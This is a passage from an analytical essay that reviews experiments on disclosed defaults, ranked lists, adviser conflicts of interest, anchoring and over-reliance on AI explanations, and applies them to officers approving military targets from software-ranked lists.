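Converting these values of g into the share of a default's effect that remains after disclosure requires knowing the size of the undisclosed effect. Suppose it is 0.5 on the same scale, a figure invented for the example. Adding 0.12 makes the retained share 0.62/0.5, or 1.24. Subtracting 0.09, as PET suggests, makes it 0.82, and at the bottom of PET's interval it is 0.46. The pooled evidence is compatible with disclosure removing about half of a default's effect and with disclosure increasing it.

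The studies are also narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 comparisons, and one of the few exceptions is an experiment on list order by Zhuo and colleagues. Only two studies took place in the field, most involved hypothetical choices or small stakes, and none resembled an officer deciding whether to destroy a building. Two of the meta-analysis's four authors had run some of the experiments in it.

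### What participants noticed and what the notice did

Michaelsen's review showed that many participants do not understand the disclosures they read. He also cites an experiment in which 71 percent of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two other studies, about a third of participants noticed the preselected option unaided, and almost 60 percent did when a notice mentioned it. The "aware" and "unaware" groups in these experiments therefore overlap a good deal.

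Disclosure can look weaker than awareness is, because some people notice a default without being told and others miss it even after disclosure. Suppose noticing a default frees a person from it completely. If a third of people notice it unaided, 67 in 100 remain under its influence. If 60 percent notice it after disclosure, 40 in 100 do. The default then keeps 40/67, or 0.60, of its effect, close to the 0.57 in the advance-directive experiment, even though awareness worked perfectly for everyone who had it. Awareness is probably less powerful in practice, because Michaelsen points to a few experiments in which people who had noticed the default behaved much like everyone else.

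He also argues that a disclosure can be a "double nudge", because the notice may itself steer people. In one experiment, a disclosure message affected behaviour slightly more than the default it described, and the two together had a larger effect than either alone. Comparing a nudge plus a notice with a nudge alone can't show whether people saw through the nudge or followed the notice.

The researcher usually does the nudging and often benefits from the nudged choice, for example when people agree to answer extra questions without pay. Many participants come from online panels where their payment depends on researchers' approval. Making the default more obvious can then show them more clearly what the researcher wants. Michaelsen doubts that such results carry over to public policy, where citizens do not depend on the nudger in the same way.

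An approver, however, does depend on the people who prepare her list. Her headquarters assesses her performance and gives her orders. If it tells her that the software preselected target A because the command values targets of that kind, she may reasonably take that as an instruction. Such a reaction is a flaw in an experiment on citizens, but it could be realistic in a military staff, where disclosure might then increase her compliance.

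Michaelsen nevertheless thinks the trials rule out the possibility that learning about a nudge makes people strongly object to it. If it did, so many experiments would have shown some sign of that, and they don't.

### Why people keep a default they know about

Several explanations fit the persistence of disclosed defaults, and they have different consequences for whether an approver's choice is her own.

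People may take the default as advice. In the advance-directive experiment, the notice said that other participants had received the opposite default. That should have removed any advice, yet a gap of 9.5 points remained. Advice may still account for part of the reduction in the default's effect, because the notice both pointed out the default and showed that it recommended nothing. An officer who follows a preselection as advice can pass the test of dependence, provided the preselection carries information about the target. She can pass the test of endorsement if she would still trust her adviser after learning how the adviser chose. She isn't answerable if all she can say is "the staff picked it".

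Keeping the default may be easier. Participants in the advance-directive experiment had to tick a box and add initials to depart from it. But on the second form everyone had to enter an answer, so keeping a choice took as much work as changing it. A gap of 11 points still remained among those who had read the notice late. Loewenstein and colleagues allow that people may have been too lazy to think again, and a fresh form doesn't prevent that. An officer who keeps target A for this reason fails the test of dependence, and she would probably be ashamed to endorse her choice. If she never read the file, she isn't answerable either.

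Steffel and colleagues favour a third explanation, which resembles anchoring, the tendency of a starting value to pull later judgments towards it. A default gives people a reference point, so they think first of reasons to keep it and of what they would lose by leaving it, and these early reasons weigh more than later ones. They argue that knowing about the default does not help because people do not know how to reverse this process.

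This explanation poses a problem for the tests of authorship. An officer who finds sound reasons for a preselected target A can pass the tests of answerability and endorsement, even though she would have found sound reasons for B if the software had preselected it. Only the test of dependence detects this influence, which disclosure has not reduced.

Defenders of disclosure prefer to read keeping a default as consent, but agreement alone cannot explain the gap in the advance-directive experiment. The researchers assigned the defaults at random, so each group should have contained about the same share of people who wanted comfort. Participants could at most have been content with either answer. Agreement is a better explanation when the nudge points in one direction. Michaelsen reports that in one of the experiments by Steffel and colleagues, disclosure reduced people's choice of luxury features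 for an apartment but not their choice of environmentally friendly ones. An officer who agrees with the aim behind a preselection easily passes the test of endorsement, but she still has to show that this target serves the aim. If she agrees that command posts matter, she still has to show that the preselected building is a command post and not, for example, a warehouse.

Finally, people may not have understood the notice. If so, the experiment shows little about the effect of knowledge, and an approver who skimmed the warning is in the same position on all three tests as before.

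### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true of different people, or even of one person, but an army could estimate how much each contributes. Suppose officers in an exercise repeatedly choose between two staged targets, and the software ticks one of them at random. Some officers receive no notice. The others are told which box is ticked and that people tend to keep ticked options, but at first not how the software chose. Researchers can then change the procedure for some of the officers and see whether the effect of the tick changes.

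| Explanation | Change to the procedure | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officers learn that the software ticked the box at random | The effect disappears |
| Effort | Officers must type the name of whichever target they choose | The effect shrinks |
| Reference point | Officers write down why they prefer one target or the other before choosing | The effect shrinks, although the notice alone did little |
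| Agreement | Officers state their priorities before seeing any target | The effect is confined to ticked targets that fit those priorities |
| Notice not understood | Officers must answer a question about the notice correctly before they continue | The effect shrinks |

The reference-point test should use a neutral question that makes officers consider both options together, as Steffel and colleagues wanted, because asking them to argue for the unticked target first would push them towards it. In the comprehension test, researchers should not simply discard officers who answer incorrectly. Michaelsen warns that excluding people from only one group leaves groups that differ in more than what they know.

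Such an experiment would need about 6,400 decisions before researchers tested any of the five changes. They would need about 1,600 in each of four groups, covering both positions of the tick with and without the notice, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall in the default's effect from 17 points to 10. With 20 decisions each, 320 officers would reach 6,400, but one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the army would need more officers than that.

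## Whether disclosure works differently for ranked lists and for advice

Unlike an answer already ticked on a form, a strike on a ranked target goes ahead only if someone approves it. Approving the top target takes as much effort as approving the third, so laziness explains less of any preference for the top one. A ranking is also presented as reflecting merit. People who learn that researchers ticked a box at random have a reason to ignore the tick, but an approver who learns that software sorts targets by value, confidence and urgency has a reason to trust the order. Disclosure could therefore make people less likely to follow a default but more likely to follow a ranking.

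### Products sorted by carbon footprint

Zhuo and colleagues ran the most direct test of disclosed order, and the Food Standards Agency's *Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption* (2023) gives the full account. They asked 1,842 online participants to shop for a meal for two in a simulated supermarket, choosing one of six products in each of six categories. A third saw the products in random order. Another third saw them sorted from the smallest carbon footprint to the largest, with no explanation. The rest saw the sorted list under a box with an explanation of the order and its purpose, which was to make sustainable choices easier. The explanation didn't include a warning that people tend to favour whatever comes first.

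Participants chose one of the three greenest products 59.5 percent of the time from the random list, 58.8 percent from the unexplained sorted list and 59.6 percent from the explained one. Michaelsen correctly counts this among the studies in which disclosure had no influence, but there was no order effect for disclosure to reduce. The retained share, calculated as 0.1/−0.7, or −0.14, is therefore meaningless here. The study is unlikely to have missed a large order effect, since its 95 percent interval rules out a rise of more than about two points from unexplained sorting.

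Order affects what shoppers choose in other settings. The agency cites an experiment in which sorting an online supermarket's food by saturated fat lowered that fat's share of energy from 25.7 to 20.7 percent. Zhuo's participants seem to have relied on tastes they already had. Even in the random list, they chose products in most positions about equally often, and they were more likely to choose cheap ones.

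Although the explanation appeared at the top of every page, only 19.5 percent of the participants shown it could later say that the products were ranked by sustainability. The figure was 34.2 percent on desktop computers and 14.2 percent on phones, which most people used. Those who answered correctly chose greener products more often, but they may have noticed the explanation because they cared about the environment.

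Michaelsen reports that disclosure also made no detectable difference in two field studies of healthy food placement, by Kroese and colleagues and by Cheung and colleagues. Bruns and colleagues list samples of 589 and 1,090 for Cheung's two experiments. The agency notes that many of Kroese's customers missed the disclosure. Moving food also changes how easily people can reach it, whereas an approver can open the third file on a screen as easily as the first.

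### Search results that favour one candidate

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) found that the order of search results had a large effect on voting preferences, and tested two warnings meant to reduce it. The researchers recruited 3,600 people online, mostly in the United States, shortly before the 2015 British election. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, said how they would vote, and then had up to 15 minutes to research the two men on a mock search engine.

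All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw them ranked from most favourable to Cameron to most favourable to Miliband, a second saw the reverse, and a third saw pages alternating between those favouring each man. Some participants got no warning, some saw a banner saying that the ranking was biased towards a named candidate, and some saw the banner plus a label beside each result showing whom it favoured.

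The researchers measured the effect as the percentage rise, after the search, in the number of people intending to vote for the candidate their results favoured. They also measured it as the gap between the Cameron and Miliband groups' average preferences on an 11-point scale. The gap comes closer to measuring how much preferences depended on order, because the two groups had the same evidence in opposite orders.

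| Warning | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Retained share | Gap in preferences | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | (baseline) | 2.71 | (baseline) |
| Banner | 22.1% | 0.57 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

These estimates are much more precise than those from the advance-directive experiment. The published intervals for the vote figures imply a retained share of roughly 0.44 to 0.69 for the banner and 0.25 to 0.45 for the banner with labels. So a warning can remove a good part of an order effect, and a detailed one most of it, but only alternating the results eliminated it.

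The labels seem to have worked by showing people which pages favoured the other candidate, so that they could read them. Participants who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, and clicks rose markedly at the sixteenth result, where the pages began to favour that candidate. A banner alone warns readers that the list favours one side but doesn't identify the pages that favour the other.

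A warning could reduce the effect of biased results on votes even among people who showed no awareness of the bias. The researchers asked participants whether anything about the results had bothered them, and counted those who described a bias as aware of it. These made up 8.1 percent of participants without a warning, 21.5 percent with the banner and 23.4 percent with the labels. Among people who showed no awareness, the rise in votes still fell from 36.8 percent without a warning to 13.3 percent with the labels. The awareness figures are lower bounds, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone can notice a bias without being bothered by it.

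People who noticed the bias without any warning moved towards the favoured candidate by 67.9 percent, far more than those who didn't. They were a small group and the study didn't assign them to notice the bias, so awareness may not have caused the difference. Perhaps the people who read most closely were more likely both to spot the slant and to absorb the slanted pages. An officer who says she already knows the list is slanted hasn't shown that she can resist it.

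Warnings may also overcorrect. More people moved away from the favoured candidate with the labels than without a warning, which the researchers take as a sign of reactance. An approver who reacted this way would refuse a sound target because a notice had made its rank look suspicious.

The ranked items in the experiment were documents about two options, not the options themselves. The closest military equivalent is the order of intelligence reports in one target's file. If the reports that support a strike come first and an analyst's doubts come on page five, the approver may form her view before she reads the doubts. A file could label each report as supporting or opposing the strike and alternate the two kinds. Alternating is harder with a list of targets, because one target must still come first.

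### Ranking criteria that work as endorsements

In *Behavioural Study on the Transparency of Online Platforms*, written for the European Commission, Lupiáñez-Villanueva, Gaskell and colleagues (2018) tested whether and how people's choices change when they learn how a list of options was made. Veltri, Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of online platform transparency of information on consumers' choices*, report a sample of 1,600 people, divided equally between Germany, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each participant made ten choices between two restaurants in mock search results. A restaurant was listed first or third of four. The results came with either no explanation or a note, plain or highlighted, saying that the order was alphabetical or that it reflected popularity.

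The popularity note multiplied the odds of choosing a restaurant by 2.15, first place by 1.47, highlighting by 1.16 and the alphabetical note by 0.91. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on transparency in online platforms* (2018) describes the popularity note's effect as a 115 percent higher probability, but the odds rose by 115 percent, not the probability. Between two otherwise equal restaurants, the popularity note would raise the chance of being chosen from 50 to about 68 percent, and first place would raise it to about 60 percent.

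The main results give one effect for first place, averaged over all the notes, so a retained share cannot be calculated from them. They do show that a criterion can act as an endorsement. A restaurant gained from the popularity note whether it ranked first or third, although participants were not told whether "popularity" meant page visits, actual bookings or something else.

A "ranked by threat" note might likewise make an officer readier to approve everything on the list. It would sound like a judgment about each building, even if the scores came from patterns of phone calls. The order of the list might affect approvals less while total approvals rose, and a headquarters that measured only the effect of order would miss the increase.

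Veltri and colleagues conclude that greater transparency increases confidence and sales, which benefits both platforms and consumers. They also recommend letting people re-order the results, much as Article 27 does where a platform offers several rankings. Yet their follow-up questions suggest that participants' understanding was limited. About two-thirds or more said they recalled the information, but only about half of those could pick it out from a list. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Clear and intuitive disclosures benefit consumers on online marketplaces* (2022) similarly warns that how well notices about paid rankings work can vary significantly with how they are presented.

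The wording of an explanation can also affect what people choose. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose instant coffee or hotels from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote an explanation for each recommendation. Some explanations covered only the match with those preferences, and others added plain facts about sustainability. The rest presented the same facts persuasively, either by framing them or by describing what other people choose. Adding plain facts left choices essentially unchanged, although people rated those explanations more highly. Framing raised the share of sustainable choices to 69 percent, and describing other people's choices raised it to 67 percent.

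These explanations described the products and did not disclose a ranking, so the experiment has no retained share either. But it is relevant to who writes the approver's note. The statements "A is first because of its high value" and "A is first because striking it would protect our troops" might be based on the same score, and the second could push her towards approval while seeming transparent.

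People may also follow a ranking for good reason. Schleef (2026) measured people's preferences and then had them choose with the help of recommendation algorithms. Participants chose higher-ranked options, with higher expected value, when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. Careful choosers would do the same, since a good algorithm puts good options near the top.

### Advisers who disclose an interest

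A target list is also advice, and the people behind it may gain when approvers accept it. An intelligence unit might earn credit for every target struck, or a supplier might want its software to look useful. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, tests what happens when advisers admit such an interest.

Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others earned more when the estimates were high. The advisers paid more for high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive than when they did not. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

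The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects her listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel free to pursue her own interest because she has given fair warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst privately thinks a target deserves a confidence score of 6. Her unit benefits from strikes, so she enters 7, and an officer who doesn't know about the unit's interest accepts it. After that interest becomes public, the analyst enters 9, and the officer subtracts 1 to get 8. The officer responded sensibly to the disclosure, but the score is now further from the analyst's private estimate than it was before.

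Disclosing a fixed formula wouldn't change it, but the people who supply its inputs and set its weights could still feel free to exaggerate, as the advisers did. Comparing the scores analysts enter before and after a disclosure would show whether this happens.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). In the basic set-up, people chose between two lotteries, and an adviser stood to gain if they picked the worse one. Those who learned of the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but followed it more. The researchers' explanation is that disclosure turns advice into something like a request for a favour, because refusing it means denying the adviser a benefit that both of them know about.

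The pressure to comply was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party, when it was not common knowledge between the adviser and the chooser, when the chooser could change her mind later, and when she decided in private. An approver usually has few of these protections. She can withdraw an approval only until the weapon is released. If the chief of staff tells her that the command needs more strikes on high-value targets and then watches her work through the list, she knows about the influence and finds it harder to refuse. A notice from an inspector outside the chain of command might serve her better.

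The harmful effects of disclosure depend on the setting. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest and would otherwise have had to disclose it, they often avoided it and gave better advice. Disclosing that a unit's rating depends on its strike count might therefore do the most good if it led headquarters to change how it rates units before any approver saw the notice.

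### Warnings about anchors

A score can influence an approver's judgment even if the order of the list doesn't. This effect, called anchoring, is a good test of warnings because researchers can use numbers that plainly carry no information. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues found that arbitrary numbers affected people's estimates, and that people had trouble avoiding this influence even when warned about it. People who knew more about a subject were less affected.

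Epley and Gilovich found in a 2005 paper on forewarning and incentives that warnings reduced the pull of anchors that people generated themselves, but not of numbers that the experimenters supplied. An American asked when George Washington became president, for example, may generate an anchor by starting from 1776 and working forwards. Warnings apparently help in such cases because people can keep adjusting from a number they know is wrong.

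Unlike an arbitrary number, Target A's total of 6.9 may carry real information, so an officer shouldn't ignore it altogether. But if she sees the total before the file, a warning that scores sway people may do little to stop it from influencing how she reads the file. That is another reason to withhold total scores until she has recorded her own view.

### Which kind of disclosure weakened the influence

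The experiments disclosed quite different things, and the results vary accordingly.

| What people learned | Experiment | Influence after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion behind the order | Food Standards Agency | No order effect with or without disclosure |
| The criterion behind the order | Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues | Naming popularity roughly doubled the odds of choosing a listed option |
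| Which side this order favoured | Epstein and colleagues | Retained share of 0.63 |
| Which side this order and each result favoured | Epstein and colleagues | Retained share of 0.28 |
| The adviser's interest | Sah, Loewenstein and Cain | Compliance rose |
| That a supplied number would sway them | Wilson and colleagues; Epley and Gilovich | The pull persisted |

None of these experiments showed that disclosing the ranking criterion alone weakens an order effect. Zhuo found no order effect to weaken, and the Commission's published results do not give the effect of first place separately for each note. Warning people about a psychological tendency worked poorly when the experimenters supplied the anchor. Epstein and colleagues cite a similar result from Ludolph and colleagues' experiment on searches for health information, in which general warnings about misleading material did little unless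 the researchers added understandable facts.

Telling people which way a particular list leaned clearly worked. Epstein's banner said that the ranking was biased and towards whom, without explaining the ranking formula or saying that people trust top results. The word "biased" also told readers that the order was no guide to merit, which removed a good reason for following it. A headquarters that believes in its ranking would be unlikely to describe it that way.

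The notice could still include something specific and true, such as "This list favours high-value targets over well-identified ones. Target A would rank third if confidence counted as much as value." Combined with a label on each target, this would be closer to Epstein's successful warning than either the weights or a slide about order effects. None of these experiments tested such a notice on a ranking that people had reason to trust. The retained share might be higher than 0.28 in that case, because some of the order's influence would be justified.

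### Shoppers, voters, patients and approvers

Shoppers are the least like approvers, because they have bought pizza before, bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and may choose whatever they like. List order did not affect them in Zhuo's experiment because they had habits that an officer facing unfamiliar buildings lacks. Participants in the Commission's restaurant experiment are a better match, since they knew only what the screen showed them about the restaurants. But a target's file contains evidence about the target itself, so the target's place on the list should matter less.

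Epstein's voters are closer to officers approving targets. They had little prior knowledge, a set of documents in a chosen order, and limited time to reach a view. But they had nothing at stake, because most were Americans stating how they would vote in Britain, whereas officers who expect an inquiry might read further down the file. Some voters may also have changed their answers to suit researchers who had just called the ranking biased. It is less clear that prior knowledge would protect officers from the ranking's influence. Among voters who received no warning, those more familiar with the candidates shifted less if their results favoured Cameron but more if their results favoured Miliband.

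Patients also resemble approvers in that they depend on an adviser who knows more than they do and whom they may not want to offend. Sah's findings about pressure probably apply to an officer dealing with a superior, and may understate the pressure on the officer, since a patient can find another doctor. The findings apply less well to an approver working alone at a screen.

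## Whether knowing how scores were computed helps people reject wrong ones

An approver who ignores a target's place on the list can still approve the wrong building, because the score may be wrong. If disclosure gives her back the decision, it should at least help her reject wrong recommendations. Researchers have studied this mainly as over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation when the evidence to reject it was available. They usually measure it by how often people agree with an AI when it is wrong.

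### The rule, the reasons and the evidence

Target B in the worked example has a confidence score of 9. A headquarters could give the approver the general rule that turns scores into totals, the reasons for this particular score, or the evidence that would let her check it.

| What the approver gets | Example for target B | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The general rule | Value counts for 0.5, confidence for 0.3 and urgency for 0.2 | Weights that suit some targets badly |
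| The reasons for one score | "Confidence is 9 because two intercepts and the building's record point to a command post" | A reason that is weak or irrelevant |
| The underlying evidence | The intercepts, the dated record and this week's images | An old record or a misheard intercept |

If B's record were out of date, the stated reason would be no better than the weights at exposing the error, because the record would still point to a command post. Approvers can also mistake a reason for evidence, because a sentence about two intercepts reads as though somebody has checked them.

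### A hundred recommendations

Suppose software recommends 100 targets, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. The table gives invented results for an approver who works first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 9 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 5 + 81 = 86 | 4 + 87 = 91 |
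| Wrong targets approved | 5 | 6 |

A headquarters that looked only at accuracy would see a five-point gain, even though the approver let through one more wrong target per 100 recommendations. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the approver would let through ten more wrong targets each day.

Accuracy counts refusing a sound target and approving a wrong one as equally bad. An officer can often reconsider a target she has refused, though people may die in the delay if it is a launcher about to fire, but nobody can reverse a strike. If one wrong strike is as bad as refusing *k* sound targets, the approver's mistakes are as bad as refusing 5*k* + 9 sound targets without the explanation and 6*k* + 3 with it, so the explanation helps only if *k* is less than 6. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is worse than refusing six sound targets should prefer an approver without the explanation, even though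 that approver is right less often.

An approver can even score higher on accuracy by not checking the targets. If she approved all 100 without opening a file, she would be right 90 times, compared with 86 when she caught half the errors.

The explanation mainly made the approver more willing to say yes, not better at telling right targets from wrong ones. Without it, she rejected 50 percent of the wrong targets and 10 percent of the right ones. With it, she rejected 40 percent and about 3 percent. Whether that raises her accuracy depends on how often the software errs. If 40 of the 100 recommendations were wrong and she rejected the same proportions, she would make 74 correct decisions either way. If more were wrong, the explanation would lower her accuracy.

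An accuracy figure from an experiment is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a headquarters whose software errs more or less often. The share of errors that people reject is more useful, but it can change too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that people over-rely more on aids that are constantly accurate than on aids whose accuracy varies. As targeting software improves, approvers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

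### Showing people the general rule

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Like the formula in the worked example, the model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw those amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how much of the model they could see.

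People who saw a rule with only two features became better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The most revealing case was an apartment the researchers made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high, adding $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. Participants who saw the rule could see where the mistake came from, yet they corrected it less than those who saw only the price. If seeing the rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000. The researchers found the same pattern when they cut prices to a tenth to match home prices in most of the United States.

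The researchers suspected that the model's figures had distracted people from the apartment itself. To test this, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider this. The message helped people correct the model. Among those who saw it, they found no significant difference between people who could see the rule and people who couldn't.

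An officer who has the weights could make a similar mistake with target A. She might recompute the total, get 6.9, see that the software added correctly and move on without noticing the low confidence score of 4. A message such as "Confidence is unusually low for a target ranked first" would draw her attention to the target instead of the formula, but somebody would have to define "unusual" in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to spot such cases, though that model could also miss some.

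The participants were laypeople pricing homes, and they could adjust the model's price by any amount, whereas an officer can only approve or reject a strike. The study is old, but people's difficulty with a weighted sum doesn't depend on how advanced the AI is.

### Giving reasons for one recommendation

In many of the early studies that seemed to show explanations improving decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 percent alone, the AI scored 87 percent, and people helped by the AI scored 75 percent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and using the AI's answers alone would have raised it further.

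Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Participants who had its help saw its recommendation and how sure it was, as a percentage. Some also saw reasons, either highlighted words in the reviews or short arguments for LSAT answers.

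The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 percent when they also saw reasons for its answer. But reasons tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, and on beer reviews and LSAT questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. The same two effects appear in the invented example, except that there the gain is larger than the loss.

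Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people did 5 percent better with reasons for its answer than with its confidence alone. The researchers think this may be because most people could easily see those mistakes and learned to trust the AI less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, and an approver seldom gets such prompt feedback.

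People can easily give reasons for a wrong answer. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option in the LSAT questions, including the wrong ones. Staff asked to justify a target that software has already chosen could likewise find reasons for a wrong one. An officer who repeated those reasons to an inquiry would seem to pass the test of answerability, because she could cite something other than the target's rank, even if she had checked none of them.

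The researchers also had the AI give reasons for both of its top two answers when its confidence was lower. People agreed with it less on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was usually right even when its confidence was low. In each set of 50 reviews, it made 8 mistakes, 7 of them among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. It answered the other 18 of those 25 correctly.

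If these had been strikes, refusing all 25 would have stopped 7 of the 8 errors but also lost 18 sound targets. Such a rule lowers accuracy, but it is worth adopting if a wrong strike is worse than losing about 2.6 (18/7) sound targets. A headquarters could apply it using only a reliable confidence figure, without giving the officer any reasons.

### Making people commit first

Another approach is to have the approver reach a view before she sees the software's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other approaches. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and it identified the right ingredient to replace 75 percent of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.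 Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the other designs, participants had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt quick judgments and push people to think.

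The table gives the percentage of questions on which the 199 participants in the analysis found the right ingredient to replace. The researchers did not report the last row, but it follows from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| Questions | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
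| AI was right (approximate) | 40 | 72 | 67 |

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, but it helped people catch more of the AI's errors. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time with forcing, compared with 64 percent when they saw the explanation immediately. In 100 questions, forcing would add about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right. Using it makes sense if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed target. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

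The experiment does not show that committing first is better than waiting or clicking. The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, but fewer than 50 people on average used each one. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether the explanation itself did harm.

An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gives some independent support to having people commit to their own estimates first. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they learned that they would see a model. Those who then saw the model's rule corrected its errors as well as those who didn't see it. This evidence is less secure, because only a comparison between separate experiments suggests that committing first made the difference.

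Officers might not like the procedure. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a headquarters that let its staff pick the screen they liked best might well end up with a less safe one. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, they improved significantly on the complete task, while the others improved only at finding the ingredient to replace.

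Committing first also records the officer's judgment before the score can influence it. Her headquarters could count how often she switched from refusing a target to approving it after seeing the score, and how many of those targets later proved wrong. If there are too many candidates for this, headquarters could reserve the procedure for targets it is about to strike.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

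Explanations have reduced over-reliance on AI in some experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by being right. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, but people may as well trust the AI if reading the explanation takes as much work as the task.

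In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but had no detectable effect in small and medium ones. Solving such a large maze alone is slow, but anyone can follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, since people had to trace the route themselves. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

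These results are the best evidence in favor of explanations. They suggest that an explanation works when the task is hard and the explanation makes errors easy to see, and that people check more carefully when they have more to gain. A targeting screen could meet some of these conditions. If a model scored a building highly because it counted six military vehicles outside, the software could outline them on the image, and an officer could see in seconds that two were school buses. A paragraph describing the vehicles would be more like the written directions, because she would have to search the image herself.

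But a target may be harder to check than a route through a maze, where a wall shows that the route is wrong. An officer can confirm that the vehicles in a picture are military and still not know who is in the building. If the software has scored a person by patterns of phone calls, there may be nothing she can check by eye. The researchers also made sure that every wrong exit came with a route that exposed the error, whereas a real system can support a wrong target with an explanation that looks sound.

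An officer has far more reason to be right than a study participant earning 50 cents for a maze. But effort is also harder for her to spare if her headquarters expects a decision every few minutes, and the studies did not test people under that kind of pressure.

### Explanations written by language models

Newer systems can write their explanations in fluent prose. Drinkall lists American military contracts for decision aids built on language models, including Thunderforge, which the Pentagon began funding in 2025 to help draft plans and compare courses of action. An officer using such a system could ask why a target scored highly and get a well-argued paragraph in reply.

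A language model's explanation might reveal nothing about how the targets were ranked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such explanations give reasons an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model gave it. A model asked about B's confidence score of 9 could argue for a 9 without reporting how the score was computed.

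Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations in a preregistered experiment, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. The 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question first, and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers prepared all the responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity.

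Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers by less, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones. In the terms used for target B, explanations made people more agreeable, while sources made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That could be especially harmful in targeting, where a follow-up question to an analyst may be the last chance to discover that a record is old.

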